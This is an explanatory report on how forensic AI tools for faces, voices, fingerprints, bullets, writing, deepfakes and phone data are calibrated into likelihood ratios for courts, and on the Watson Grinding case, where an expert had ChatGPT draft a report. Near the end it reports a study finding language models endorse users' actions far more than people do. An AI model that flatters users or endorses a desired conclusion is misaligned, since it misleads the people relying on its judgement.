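Developers can fairly answer that testing matters more than access to the code. Reading the code won't show whether a model of stutter fits real DNA, and some coding mistakes are harmless. But tests can miss an error that affects only unusual samples. The 2021 comparison of STRmix with EuroForMix uncovered a coding mistake in how EuroForMix handled stutter, after laboratories had been using the program for years. The researchers noticed the mistake because the two programs' likelihood ratios diverged for some samples. Since EuroForMix is open source, anyone could then look up the faulty lines.

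## Which tools for faces, voices, fingerprints, firearms and writing are calibrated?

DNA programs calculate a likelihood ratio directly, but most tools for faces, voices, fingerprints, bullets and writing produce only a raw score. A court can treat that score as a strength of support only if someone has converted it into a likelihood ratio and tested the conversion on material like that in the case. Voice comparison has the best public evidence from such tests, and a large study in November 2026 added substantial evidence for faces. There is far less for fingerprints, firearms and handwriting.

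Voice comparison is ahead partly because many of the methods started there. According to AUDIAS (2026), a research group at the Autonomous University of Madrid, speaker-recognition researchers proposed score-based likelihood ratios, ways to calibrate them and the scoring rules for testing them. Other forensic fields, including chemistry and DNA, later adopted these methods.

### Cllr across the disciplines

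Van Lierop and colleagues sorted the publications in their survey by discipline. Their search ended in October 2022, so the table is a baseline for the newer results below.

| Discipline | Publications reporting Cllr | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Voices | 93% | 0.0002 to 0.98 |
| Faces | 86% | 0.12 to 1.66 |
| Glass, paint and other traces | 81% | Mostly below 0.4 |
| Fingerprints | 50% | Few |
| Authorship | 100% (8 publications) | 3 |
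| Signatures | 3 publications | 8, mostly around 0.6 |
| Firearms | Very few | 1 or 2 |
| DNA | 0% | None |

These values make the tools look better than they typically are, because the survey kept only the best model for each dataset. All eight authorship publications also came from the same author or authors. For DNA, the survey's explanation is partly habit and partly that clean profiles separate people so well that Cllr would be close to zero.

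It is hard to picture what a Cllr of 0.6 means. Imagine a tool that never misleads and gives every pair the same ratio R in the right direction. Its Cllr is log₂(1 + 1/R), so a Cllr of c corresponds to:

**R = 1 / (2ᶜ − 1)**

A Cllr of 0.6 is equivalent to giving a ratio of about 2 in the correct direction for every pair. A Cllr of 0.35 corresponds to a ratio of about 3.6, 0.13 to about 11, and 0.02 to about 72. Real tools produce a mixture of strong correct ratios and a few misleading ones, so a tool with a Cllr of 0.42 can still produce ratios in the hundreds. Still, the conversion shows that a typical signature system adds little, and that voice tools range from about 7,000 down to barely more than 1.

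### Faces

NIST has for years tested face-recognition algorithms that vendors submit. It typically sets a similarity score that very few pairs of images of different people reach, then counts how many pairs of the same person fall below it. Hypothetically, if 99% of same-person pairs and 1 in 100,000 different-person pairs reach the threshold, a "match" has a likelihood ratio of 99,000.

That ratio is an average over every score above the threshold, so it is too high for a pair that barely passes and too low for a near-perfect one. It also applies only to the photographs in the test, which may be much better than a still from a shop's camera. It may not apply to the suspect's demographic group either. In NIST's 2019 study, false-match rates differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100 (Geradts, 2026, *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*). If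 the rate for the suspect's group were ten times the average, the ratio would fall from 99,000 to 9,900.

Geradts, who has more than thirty years of casework experience at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, examined how face recognition scores are converted into likelihood ratios. There are almost no large collections of CCTV images of known people from many groups, so he generated 4,991 artificial people from 18 ancestry groups. He rendered each person in passport photographs, everyday scenes, degraded CCTV stills and simulated video, and ran eight recognition systems on nearly 690,000 pairs. One of the systems, which he calls System C, was a commercial product used in forensic practice. He converted the scores by logistic regression, limited extreme ratios, and used different people for calibration and testing.

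| Images | Cllr, System C | Cllr, newest open-source system | Same-person pairs that System C missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes, good quality | 0.115 | 0.090 | 13% |
| CCTV stills | 0.127 | 0.115 | 17% |
| Video | 0.347 | 0.362 | 44% |

The last column uses a threshold that 1 in 1,000 different-person pairs pass, set separately for each kind of image. On video, a match at that threshold has a likelihood ratio of about 560, which is useful evidence. A failure to match has a ratio of about 0.44, which only slightly favours different people, so it gives weak support to a defence argument that the defendant is not the person in the video.

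Geradts also found that using a single conversion for everyone gave wrong ratios for some groups. The groups hardly differed on passport photographs, but on CCTV stills and video, false matches were two to three times as common as average for Afro-Caribbean, South Asian and Southeast Asian people, and very rare for Europeans. On average, the conversion overstated the ratio for Indonesian faces by a factor of about 2 and understated it for Northern European faces by a factor of about 2.6. A reported ratio of 100 should therefore be closer to 50 for an Indonesian suspect and 260 for a Northern European one. The overall Cllr does not show these differences. The newest system was the most accurate on stills but had the largest differences between groups on video.

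Some of this difference between groups could come from the artificial faces, since image generators make people in some groups look too much alike. The effect was roughly half as large with a second generator. But real photographs showed a bias in the same direction. The groups differed by a factor of 6 to 15, depending on the system, on one set of 800 real people, and by a factor of only about 2 on a cleaner set. The bias is real, but nobody can yet say how large it is for a particular camera and suspect.

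One remedy, calibrating each group separately, would require the laboratory to establish the suspect's ancestry and include it in the calculation, and it did not improve the overall Cllr in this study. Geradts prefers to adjust each score by comparing the questioned face with 600 unrelated faces, which needs no demographic labels. A version that used only the 100 closest faces halved the differences on synthetic video. But on real surveillance images, it gave 4–7% of different-person pairs a likelihood ratio above 1, compared with 0.5% for the version that used all 600.

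That test on real images covered 130 mostly Croatian people filmed from up to 4.2 metres away. A conversion built entirely from synthetic CCTV stills, together with the 600-face adjustment, gave System C a Cllr of 0.020, compared with 0.018 for a conversion built from the real images. The closeness of these results is encouraging for laboratories that lack suitable data, but Geradts picked the combination after trying several, so the result needs testing on other cameras and more varied people.

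Between 7% and 9% of synthetic look-alike pairs received a likelihood ratio above 100, whereas the 1-in-k bound would allow at most 1% of ordinary different-person pairs to score that high. This matters when a suspect comes from a face search. The search selects people from a database because they resemble the person in the image, so the realistic alternative is that the suspect is a look-alike, and a ratio calculated for a random stranger is too high.

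The other finding is that System C, with its default minimum distance between the eyes, found no face in 22% of the images. Most of these showed small faces in CCTV and video. Lowering the minimum cut the failures to 3.3%. A laboratory that kept the default would have tested the system mainly on the easier images without noticing.

Geradts reports that face recognition scores are increasingly presented as likelihood ratios in casework. In US criminal cases, by contrast, face recognition is mostly used to generate investigative leads.

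### Voices

Most forensic voice comparison still relies on linguists who listen to the recordings and measure features of the speech, according to *From understanding to justifying*. Some laboratories now also use speaker comparison software. *How we use automatic speaker comparison in forensic practice* describes how Van der Vloed and Cambier-Langeveld's laboratory prepared to combine the two methods, and includes their explanation of the software for readers of forensic reports. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) allows examiners to use a verbal likelihood-ratio scale if the available data can't support a number, provided that they explain their reasoning, the evidence behind it and the uncertainty.

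Speaker recognition software has improved greatly, though not steadily. Harrington, Hughes and Harrison (2025), in *Variability in performance across four generations of automatic speaker recognition systems*, tested four kinds of speaker model on the same British mobile-phone calls. Three came with VOCALISE, a program that many forensic laboratories use. The researchers calibrated each model on 50 men and tested it on 48 others.

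| Speaker model | Cllr | Error rate when both kinds of error are equally common |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture (early 2000s) | 0.97 | 44.5% |
| i-vector (early 2010s) | 0.67 | 23.5% |
| x-vector (neural network) | 0.13 | 3.0% |
| ECAPA-TDNN (newer neural network) | 0.27 | 7.0% |

The oldest model was almost useless on these calls, so a court should be wary of any validation study that predates neural networks, favourable or not. The newest model, ECAPA-TDNN, did worse than the x-vector model before it. The researchers suspect the telephone audio is the cause, because the published versions of ECAPA-TDNN that beat x-vectors were trained on recordings with a wider range of frequencies. An upgrade therefore needs its own test, and *Validation of an ECAPA-TDNN system for Forensic Automatic Speaker Recognition* (Sigona and Grimaldi, 2024) reports one for several variants of ECAPA-TDNN under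 casework conditions.

Harrington and colleagues also looked at results for individual speakers, as well as the averages. The x-vector model separated 38 of the 48 men perfectly from everyone else. For eight of the other ten, a single recording caused most of the imperfect separation. Compared with the same man's other calls, it might have more background noise, a more distant microphone or a raised voice. The last two men each resembled one other speaker. An examiner can hear many of the recording problems before running the software and look for test data that share them, but a resemblance between two speakers is harder to anticipate.

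Language can upset the conversion too. Reuter and Jessen (2025), in *On the influence of language similarity in non-target speaker verification trials*, ran an ECAPA-TDNN system on pairs of different speakers reading sentences aloud. The system had learned mainly from English. These are its average scores for pairs of different women:

| Languages of the two speakers | Average score |
|---|---|
| English and English | 0.12 |
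| Russian and Russian | 0.29 |
| Mandarin and Mandarin | 0.39 |
| Russian and Croatian | 0.25 |
| Russian and English | 0.08 |

Two different Mandarin-speaking women score 0.39 on average. A laboratory with only English calibration data would treat that score as unusually high for two different people, and would report support for "same speaker". If no Mandarin data exist, a related language may be a better substitute than English. In the study, similar languages produced similar shifts in scores, but mainly when the system had been trained on several languages that did not include the ones being compared.

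Unlike most forensic tools, voice software can be challenged as unnecessary because judges and jurors can listen to the recordings themselves. In *United States v. Arce-Lopez* (2013), a federal court in Puerto Rico excluded a voice expert because it considered the jury "perfectly well-equipped" to compare the voices. In *R v Dunstan* (2018), an appeal hearing in Ontario, Morrison presented a likelihood ratio from automatic software and a validation study done under the conditions of the case. The cross-examining lawyer asked why the judge couldn't listen to the recordings instead.

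Basu, Bali and colleagues, including Morrison, tested that question in *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts* (2022). They copied the conditions of a real case, in which the questioned recording was a landline call with background talking and the known recording came from a police-style interview in an echoing room. Each clip lasted about 15 seconds. The researchers calibrated their software, E3FS3, for these conditions and ran it on 61 pairs of recordings, while 169 people listened to the same pairs and gave their own ratios.

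E3FS3 had a Cllr of 0.42, and its likelihood ratios for same-speaker pairs went up to about 750. The best listener scored a Cllr of 0.51. About 60% of the listeners scored 1 or above, so a court would have learned as much or more from a tool that always gave a likelihood ratio of 1. Australian listeners did better than North Americans with the same Australian recordings, and Spanish-speaking listeners did worst. Online volunteers may try less hard than a judge would, but most judges are unlikely to outperform the best of the 169 listeners.

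Groups did better than that. In the third part of *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts*, Bali, Basu and colleagues (2024) asked 23 groups of 5 to 12 people to discuss 12 of the pairs and agree on a ratio. Five groups had a lower Cllr than the software, which scored 0.60 on these pairs. The software had a lower error rate than only about half of the groups. The groups' ratios were much closer to 1 than the software's. This has little effect on error rates but gives the court weaker evidence.

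The test was somewhat unfair to the software, because the researchers chose the 12 pairs to cover its whole range of results, including its worst. Twelve randomly chosen pairs would typically have given it a Cllr of about 0.41. With so few pairs, the result for groups is much less certain than the one for individuals. Bali and colleagues advise judges and juries not to attempt the comparison themselves, and the individual results support that advice for judges sitting alone.

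E3FS3 also uses x-vectors, but its Cllr of 0.42 is about three times that of the x-vector model on British calls. The British recordings were cleaner and had at least 41 seconds of speech. On full-length recordings from the same Australian collection, E3FS3 had a Cllr of 0.21. A vendor's best figure is therefore a poor guide to performance on a short, noisy recording, even when the technology is the same.

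### Fingerprints

Most fingerprint software only searches for candidates, and few tools quantify the strength of the evidence. The best-known in the US is FRStat, a 2017 tool that Henry Swofford and colleagues developed at an Army forensic laboratory. An examiner marks the features that seem to correspond in the two prints. FRStat measures how closely their positions and directions agree and compares the result with results from known pairs. *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (Rogers and Vanderplas, 2023) quotes FRStat's standard wording, in which "this amount of correspondence" is a stated number of times more probable if the prints have the same source than if they have different ones.

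This is a graded conclusion in the correct form, since it concerns the findings and names both propositions. But the amount of correspondence measures only similarity, so the ratio will tend to be too high for common ridge arrangements and too low for rare ones, as with the glass fragments earlier. The result also depends on which features the examiner chose to mark.

Models that take rarity into account have existed for more than a decade, and researchers published further fingerprint work in 2024. These models can reach likelihood ratios of 100,000 or more from a handful of minutiae. By the rule of three, confirming even a ratio of 100,000 by testing alone would take about 300,000 independent different-source pairs, all similar in quality to the mark in the case. Half of the fingerprint publications in van Lierop and colleagues' survey gave no Cllr, so outsiders often can't compare models.

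Courts seldom see any of these numbers, because fingerprint examiners, at least in 2021, mostly formed their opinions without software and reported an "identification".

### Firearms

A rifled gun barrel has raised strips, called lands, that scratch the bullet as it passes. A method that Hare and colleagues published in 2017 compares those scratches. Rogers and Vanderplas describe the steps:

1. Scan the surface that each land has marked, in three dimensions.
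2. Take a cross-section where the scratches are stable, and trim the edges.
3. Smooth it twice to obtain a profile of peaks and valleys, called a signature.
4. Measure how well two signatures agree in several respects, and feed the measurements to a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. It returns a score from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat this for every pair of lands, find the rotation at which the two bullets agree best, and average the scores along it.

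The last step alone means that the final score is not a probability. Two bullets with six lands each can line up in six ways, and the method reports the score for the best of the six. Bullets from different guns are therefore also scored on whichever alignment happens to match best.

Rogers and Vanderplas wrote mock testimony based on real bullet scans, which shows how such scores might reach a court. Two test shots from the suspect's gun scored 0.976 with each other. In one version, the questioned bullet scored 0.989 and the witness concluded that the bullets were "most likely fired from the same barrel". In another, it scored 0.34 and the witness called the comparison inconclusive.

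Neither conclusion follows from the score. "Most likely" is a claim about the proposition, so it requires prior odds. A score of 0.34 might be strong evidence for different guns if bullets from the same gun almost never score so low. But it could favour the same gun if nearly all bullets from different guns score below 0.1. To find out, someone would have to collect scores from many same-gun and different-gun pairs, fired from similar guns with similar ammunition. Those scores could then be used to convert the 0.34 into a likelihood ratio. A 2020 study took the necessary step of testing the method on gun models that weren't in its training data, but good separation between same-gun and different-gun pairs doesn't supply that conversion.

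NIST's method for cartridge cases, which its researchers introduced in 2012, divides the image of one cartridge case into a grid of small cells and searches the other image for the best match to each. If the same gun fired both, the best matches for many cells should share the same shift and rotation. Otherwise the matches should be scattered. The program counts the cells that agree, and the original rule treated six or more as a match between the cartridge cases. That count is a raw score too, and the rule has the cliff edge described earlier, between five agreeing cells and six.

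Researchers at the Netherlands Forensic Institute have worked out how often same-gun and different-gun pairs produce each score for some firearm marks. Vergeer, who works there, includes firearm toolmarks in a list of evidence types with published likelihood-ratio systems. But by late 2022 the whole discipline had only one or two values of Cllr, a measure of how well such systems perform, so there was almost nothing to compare a system with.

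For cartridge cases, the most informative public figure is still one for human examiners. The study by Guyll and colleagues found a ratio of about 177 for an examiner's "identification". A developer who wanted software to replace the examiner could run it on the same cartridge cases and publish the ratios.

### Handwriting and authorship

Handwriting comparison examines the shapes a pen leaves, while authorship comparison examines word choice and punctuation. Researchers have published several likelihood-ratio methods for handwriting, but the signature systems in the 2022 survey performed modestly, with Cllr values clustered around 0.6. Signatures are short and vary even when the same person writes them, so part of that weakness probably lies in the evidence itself, and no method of converting scores to likelihood ratios could remove it.

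Authorship research has advanced faster. The Japanese blog study by Ghatpande and colleagues reached a Cllr of 0.325 with its best combination of systems. The researchers split 2,287 authors into five batches and rotated them so that each round used different people for training, calibration and testing. Combining counts of stylistic details with scores from language models strengthened the likelihood ratios that supported the correct conclusion and weakened those that supported the wrong one.

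A Cllr of 0.325 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 4 for every pair. That is useful, but each comparison used two blog posts of about 1,000 characters each, written in the same genre within the same year by people who had no reason to disguise their style. Comparing an anonymous threat with a suspect's work emails would be harder, and suitable calibration texts would be scarce.

*Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, by Barlow, Nini and Manino, argues that no existing authorship method produces well-calibrated likelihood ratios without a separate conversion. Neural systems such as LUAR and STAR return the similarity between two lists of numbers, which is useful only for ranking candidate authors. The older Impostors Method returns a score from 0 to 1, but like the bullet score, it is not a probability.

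Even with data, the result of the conversion depends partly on how the analyst makes different-author pairs. The analyst can compare the disputed text with other people's texts, compare the suspect's texts with other people's texts, or leave out the case texts entirely. These options can give systematically different ratios, and there is little evidence about which is best, so an analyst who reports a ratio should state which option they used.

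Barlow and her co-authors tried to avoid the conversion by using LambdaG, a method that hides the topic words in each text and measures how much better the remaining grammar fits the suspect's writing than it fits a set of reference texts. Its output already has the form of a likelihood ratio but tends to be too extreme for long or repetitive texts, because a repeated habit counts again each time it appears. One correction adjusts for length, and the other, the Hapax Correction, adjusts for how much unique material the text contains relative to its size.

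The researchers compared both with logistic regression on 15 collections, from academic papers to text messages. The Hapax Correction had a lower Cllr than logistic regression in about 45% of tests. It came within 5% of logistic regression in a little over half of the rest, and was noticeably worse in roughly a quarter of all tests. That is a reasonable trade-off when no calibration texts exist, though the analyst would then probably lack texts for checking the result too.

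Likelihood ratios for authorship have so far been used mainly in research. Barlow and her co-authors describe their use in forensic text comparison as "comparatively nascent", whereas DNA laboratories have reported ratios for decades.

### How the tools compare

The table groups the tools by the public evidence for their calibration. A tool near the bottom may still distinguish well between sources, but a court has no tested way to tell from its output how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion.

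| Calibration evidence | Tool | Main result | Use in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, under conditions close to casework | E3FS3 (voices) | Cllr 0.42 on short, noisy clips and 0.21 on full-length recordings (Basu and colleagues) | An Ontario hearing received a ratio from software of this type |
| Public, under conditions close to casework | VOCALISE with x-vectors (voices) | Cllr 0.13 on British mobile calls (Harrington and colleagues) | Wide use in casework |
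| Public, mostly on simulated images | System C (faces) | Cllr 0.127 on synthetic CCTV stills and 0.020 on real surveillance images of 130 people (Geradts) | Use in forensic practice, but not as trial evidence in the US |
| Public, on everyday texts | Combined system for Japanese (authorship) | Cllr 0.325 (Ghatpande and colleagues) | Research only |
| Public, on everyday texts | LambdaG with the Hapax Correction (authorship) | Better than logistic regression, or within 5% of it, in about three-quarters of tests | Research only |
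| Limited | FRStat (fingerprints) | A ratio based on similarity, without the rarity of the features | Rare |
| Limited | Signature systems | Cllr mostly around 0.6 (van Lierop and colleagues) | Mainly research |
| Scores or accuracy figures only | Hare's bullet score | A score from 0 to 1, tested on new types of gun | Mock testimony |
| Scores or accuracy figures only | NIST's cell matching (cartridge cases) | A count of agreeing cells | Mainly research |
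| Scores or accuracy figures only | Algorithms in NIST's face tests | Error rates at a fixed threshold | Investigative leads |

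## Can fake-media detectors, phone-data classifiers and chatbots give courts usable conclusions?

The tools for faces, voices and bullets compare a trace with a sample from a suspect. Other AI tools answer different questions, such as whether a video is a deepfake (a realistic AI-generated fake) or what a phone's owner was doing at a particular time. A likelihood ratio works for these questions too, but it compares different propositions, such as "an AI system generated this video" and "a camera recorded it". So far, phone-data software has come closest to giving courts a tested ratio. Deepfake detectors can do so only when someone has tested them on files similar to the disputed one, and a chatbot's opinion has no established strength, whether categorical or graded.

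### What "97% fake" means

A deepfake detector is usually a neural network trained on labelled examples of real and fake media. It returns a number from 0 to 1, which a vendor may display as a percentage. The law firm Kennedys warns in *86% fake* that many detection methods are proprietary and calls manual validation essential.

Suppose a detector returns 0.97 for a video and its percentages were accurate for the examples it learned from. The odds that the video is fake are then 0.97 / 0.03, or about 32 to 1. The likelihood ratio behind the same "97% fake" display depends on how many of those examples were fake. If half were fake, the prior odds were even and the ratio is about 32. If nine in ten were fake, the prior odds were 9 to 1 and the ratio is only about 3.6.

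The percentages are often inaccurate as well, especially for fakes from an unfamiliar generator. Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, took three detectors trained on face swaps and tested each on fakes from about 20 generators. He measured how well they separated fakes from real images by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real image. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. The table shows one detector's results for four generators. The errors are average gaps, in percentage points, between the stated probability of a fake and the actual share of fakes.

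| Generator | AUC | Error of raw score | Error after a fixed conversion | Error after a conversion made for this generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlendFace | 94% | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| DDIM | 77% | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| DiT | 52% | 48 | 43 | 2 |
| PixArt | 43% | 58 | 51 | 2 |

The fixed conversion came from generators that the detector handled well, and it barely helped with the others. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), whom Biswas cites, compared 95 detectors with 200 people and also found that the detectors' confidence was poorly calibrated.

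A conversion made for the right generator worked every time, and about 100 labelled images were enough to make one. But calibration can't improve a detector's ability to tell fake images from real ones, so a detector that can't distinguish PixArt's images from photographs will return likelihood ratios close to 1 for all of them. An examiner with a disputed video also rarely knows which generator to calibrate for.

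### New generators and compressed files

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026 to make 2,420 short clips of people speaking in public. They mixed these with 271 real clips and ran nine published detectors on the set. One detector had an AUC of 94% on an earlier deepfake collection but 50% on the new set. The best of the nine reached 70% on the new set.

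The first detector's AUC fell to 35% on clips from commercial generators, so real videos usually got higher "fake" scores than fake ones did. A high score from it would have been slight evidence that a camera recorded the video. The test was hard for these detectors because they were trained on manipulated faces, and the new clips were entirely synthetic. But a court could not tell from a score of 0.97 alone that the video was of a kind the detector hadn't been trained on.

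People also did poorly. Watching without sound, they recognised 52.6% of the fake clips and 76.0% of the real ones. If every answer was either "real" or "fake", a viewer's answer of "fake" has a likelihood ratio of about 2.2.

Compression is another problem, because detectors often rely on fine detail that messaging apps and social networks discard to make files smaller. In *SynthForensics* (2026), heavy compression cut the average AUC of 15 detectors from 68% to 45% on one set of videos, and by 8 and 13 percentage points on two others. Some of the detectors that did best on uncompressed video lost 25 to 40 points on the first set.

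Detectors may also learn shortcuts, features that separate real from fake files in one dataset but have nothing to do with forgery. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites research that attributes much of the apparent progress on standard tests to such shortcuts. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that on a well-known test using deepfakes shared on social media in 2024, open-source detectors lost about half their AUC and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. *VendorBench-100* (2026) notes that these results were well below the vendors' marketing claims.

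Newer detectors are better, at least for still images. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) introduces a detector called SaySee, which scored 96.3% on images from the latest generators, while existing detectors scored at most 90.0%. Across 24 test sets, it classified 93.7% of images correctly, with real and fake images weighted equally. If it errs equally often on real and fake images, a "fake" result has a likelihood ratio of about 15, or "moderate support" on the verbal scale. But every detector, including SaySee, did poorly on one of the 24 sets, so a court would need to know which set its image resembled.

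Vendors have begun to publish their own tests. Magnet Forensics (2026) announced a study that compared its media-authentication system with 20 trained examiners on 14 video files, and presents it as evidence that courts can use to judge such tools. Even a perfect score on 14 files would not rule out an error rate of about 19%.

### Turning a detector's score into a likelihood ratio

*Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (Negroni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fake-speech detector that reports likelihood ratios. Five small models each look for one known flaw, such as jumps in pitch or unnaturally smooth sound. The system converts each model's score into a log likelihood ratio and adds the five together, which is the same as multiplying the ratios. An examiner could tell the court which flaw contributed most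 to the result.

The best version had a Cllr of 0.638, the same as a system that gave a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 in the correct direction for every recording. Negroni and colleagues tried four sets of calibration data, and only one gave a Cllr below 1. With any of the other three, a court would have done better to ignore the system. They chose the best set using the same recordings they used to report the result, so 0.638 is probably optimistic. They call the work preliminary, and their models are deliberately simple.

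*Score-based Likelihood Ratios for Deepfake Image Evidence* reports a much lower Cllr of 0.0202 for images, on the system's own test set. That is surprisingly low for a system with an equal error rate of 1.9%, and other researchers should repeat the test with unfamiliar generators. For audio, *Forensic deepfake audio detection using segmental speech features* (2025) found that some features of individual speech sounds, which examiners already measure when comparing voices, also help identify deepfakes.

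Examiners can also check other features, including the pattern a camera's sensor leaves in its images and the hum of the electrical grid in a recording. The Netherlands Forensic Institute has developed a test for signs of blood flow in the face. No single method provides definitive proof, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch researchers use heartbeat detection to unmask deepfakes*. Examiners can multiply the ratios from several checks only if the checks are independent, which they may not be, because heavy compression could spoil several at once.

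A detector's score alone doesn't justify telling a court that a video "is fake" or "is genuine". An examiner can give a graded conclusion if the laboratory has tested the detector on similar files. For example, the examiner might say (the figures are invented): "We tested 500 genuine phone videos and 500 fakes from five current generators, all sent through the same messaging app. A score this high is about 20 times more probable if one of those generators made the video than if a phone recorded it." Without such a test, the examiner should say that the score's strength as evidence is unknown.

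*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) discusses the "liar's dividend", in which someone confronted with a real recording claims that AI made it. A low "fake" score does little to refute that claim if the detector also gives low scores to most new fakes.

### What was the phone's owner doing?

An iPhone records steps, distances, floors climbed and other signs of movement. McCarthy and colleagues tested whether software could use these records to tell activities apart. Fourteen volunteers each carried four iPhones at once during the test sessions, which covered 19 activities, including walking, cycling, riding a tram, taking a lift, kicking a punching bag and dragging the bag down a hallway. Together they supplied the equivalent of 11 complete sets of sessions.

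The researchers divided the records into one-minute blocks and trained a model made of many decision trees to score them. They then converted the scores to likelihood ratios and tested all 171 possible pairs of activities. The Cllr was below 1 for 167 pairs, so the software gave at least some useful information about them. The average Cllr was 0.504, the value that would result if every block gave a likelihood ratio of about 2.4 in favor of the correct activity.

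The four failures were in telling a train from a tram, a lift going up from one going down, punching from kicking, and punching from dragging. For train and tram, the Cllr was 1.02. The software's likelihood ratios were reasonably well calibrated, and nearly all of the loss came from poor discrimination, because the phone's records of the two journeys are too similar.

Violence was harder to recognise than ordinary movement. The researchers assembled a 26-minute sequence in which someone sat, took a tram, walked, punched and kicked for two minutes, and ran away. The software chose the right type of activity for all but the two minutes of violence. It also did badly when considering all 19 activities at once, scoring 0.96 on a scale where 1 means no information. The researchers recommend the 19-activity version for investigations and a comparison of two activities for court.

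These results are modest, but they are more informative to a court than a detector's "97%", because the method produces ratios that outsiders can check with the public data and code. Phone records also change more slowly than deepfakes, and phone makers don't redesign their products to mislead classifiers. Still, the newest iPhone in the study went on sale in 2019, and the volunteers' average age was 27. An expert would need new tests for a case involving a more recent phone or an elderly suspect.

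With those tests, a court could hear that the records are, for example, 50 times more probable if the person carrying the phone was driving than if that person was sitting at home. It shouldn't hear that "the defendant was driving", because the person may have been doing something else and the records don't establish who had the phone.

Cybercheck is a commercial tool that uses online data to place people near crime scenes. Defence lawyers have contested its stated accuracy, but even a correct accuracy figure wouldn't give the strength of the evidence. If 5 of every 100 people in a test had been at the scene, a tool that always answered "elsewhere" would be 95% accurate. Without the tool's hit rate and false-positive rate, a Cybercheck result supports neither a categorical nor a graded conclusion.

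### Asking a chatbot

Unlike deepfake detectors and phone-data classifiers, which each do one task, a general-purpose language model will generate an answer to almost any question. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, 2026) tested four such models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on photographs typical of civil disputes, such as damaged parcels and dented cars. The test set contained 200 real photographs and 1,200 synthetic versions from six image generators.

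The models labelled every real photograph "real" but detected only 44% of the fakes on average. They therefore gave the label "real" to 100% of the real photographs and 56% of the fakes, a ratio of about 1.8 in favour of a real photograph. They detected only 5.9% of the fakes made with Gemini 3 Pro, which lowers the ratio to 1.06 and makes the label "real" practically worthless as evidence. The label "synthetic" is stronger evidence, but by the rule of three, 200 real photographs without a false alarm can only support a ratio of about 29.

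A chatbot will also give a confidence level if asked. "I am 95% certain" is another raw score, because the model generates the number in the same way as the rest of its answer, so it needs testing on many similar questions with known answers. In Tan's study, human participants were right 90.7% of the time when most confident and 47.6% when less confident, but a court can't assume that a chatbot's stated confidence tracks its accuracy in the same way.

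A court also cannot assume that a chatbot will give the same answer twice. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a small change in the question can change the answer. An expert can ask the question many times and report how the answers vary, but consistent answers can still be wrong. The models in Tan's study accepted about 94% of Gemini 3 Pro's fakes as genuine, so a second chatbot would usually have made the same mistake as the first.

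Chatbots also tend to agree with the person asking. *Flatter Me*, a newsletter from misaligned bits, describes a 2026 study in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues, in which 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The study concerned personal dilemmas, but there is a similar risk that a chatbot will endorse the conclusion an expert wants.

A chatbot's answer therefore doesn't justify telling a court that a photograph is fake, or how strongly the evidence supports that conclusion. An expert can use a chatbot to find things to check, and then testify about the checks.

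### ChatGPT in the Watson Grinding trial

In 2020 an explosion at Watson Grinding, a factory in Houston, killed three people and destroyed roughly 200 homes. Residents sued the manufacturer 3M, alleging it had not properly serviced the factory's gas detection system. 3M hired Josh Autenrieth of Knighthawk Engineering as an expert witness. *'Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Autenrieth asked ChatGPT to help create a report that would "show how 3M is 0% at fault".

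A lawyer for the plaintiffs suspected that AI had generated a five-page "citation overlay", according to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026). The deposition of the expert witness, Autenrieth, stopped for three hours while he collected 350 pages of ChatGPT logs. 3M had paid $90,000 for the 30-page report. The plaintiffs claimed that ChatGPT had created more than 80% of it (CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*). Autenrieth admitted in testimony that ChatGPT had produced most of the report, but he stood by his credentials (Irish Legal News' *US*).

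In August 2026 the jury awarded $61.5 million to 24 survivors and found 3M 30% responsible, according to the plaintiffs' law firm (Arnold & Itkin, *Harris County Jury Awards $61.5 Million to Survivors of Watson Grinding Explosion*, 2026). 3M is appealing, according to The Point (2026). We can't tell from the verdict how much the ChatGPT logs mattered, since the jury may have reached it on the other evidence.

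The prompt would have been a problem even if every sentence in the report had been accurate. If an expert sets out to conclude that 3M is not at fault, that conclusion is equally probable whether or not 3M is at fault. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so it gives the jury no evidence about fault. Individual facts in the report could still be useful, but the jury would have to weigh them without relying on the conclusion.

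*How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion* (Dyer, Karim and Park (2025)) describes court responses to experts' use of AI that range from a mild admonishment to exclusion. One court excluded the testimony of Professor Hancock, an expert for a state attorney general, after false citations undermined his credibility (Greenberg Traurig (2025)). Another judge declined to exclude Dr. Sawyer, whose AI tool had invented sources, because his opinions otherwise rested on reliable methods. The defence could cross-examine him about the sources instead, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog.

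A federal court in New York took a similar view of an expert who finished a report on a defective axe and then asked ChatGPT how to attach a hammer head to its handle. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, the court allowed him to use ChatGPT to confirm his opinion. That is far less troubling than starting from a chatbot's draft, but the confirmation adds little unless someone has tested how often ChatGPT rejects a bad design.

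The Point reports that at least one US court has since held that an expert's prompts are part of the expert's methodology and open to discovery. An opposing expert who has the prompts can rerun them with a different desired conclusion and see whether the chatbot's output supports it just as readily.

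## How does a machine's score affect the examiner who testifies?

An expert who consults a chatbot leaves a log that the other side can request, but an examiner who looks at a similarity score before comparing two faces may leave no record of it. The court then hears only the examiner's opinion. If the score influenced that opinion, a graded machine result has become a human conclusion, often a categorical one.

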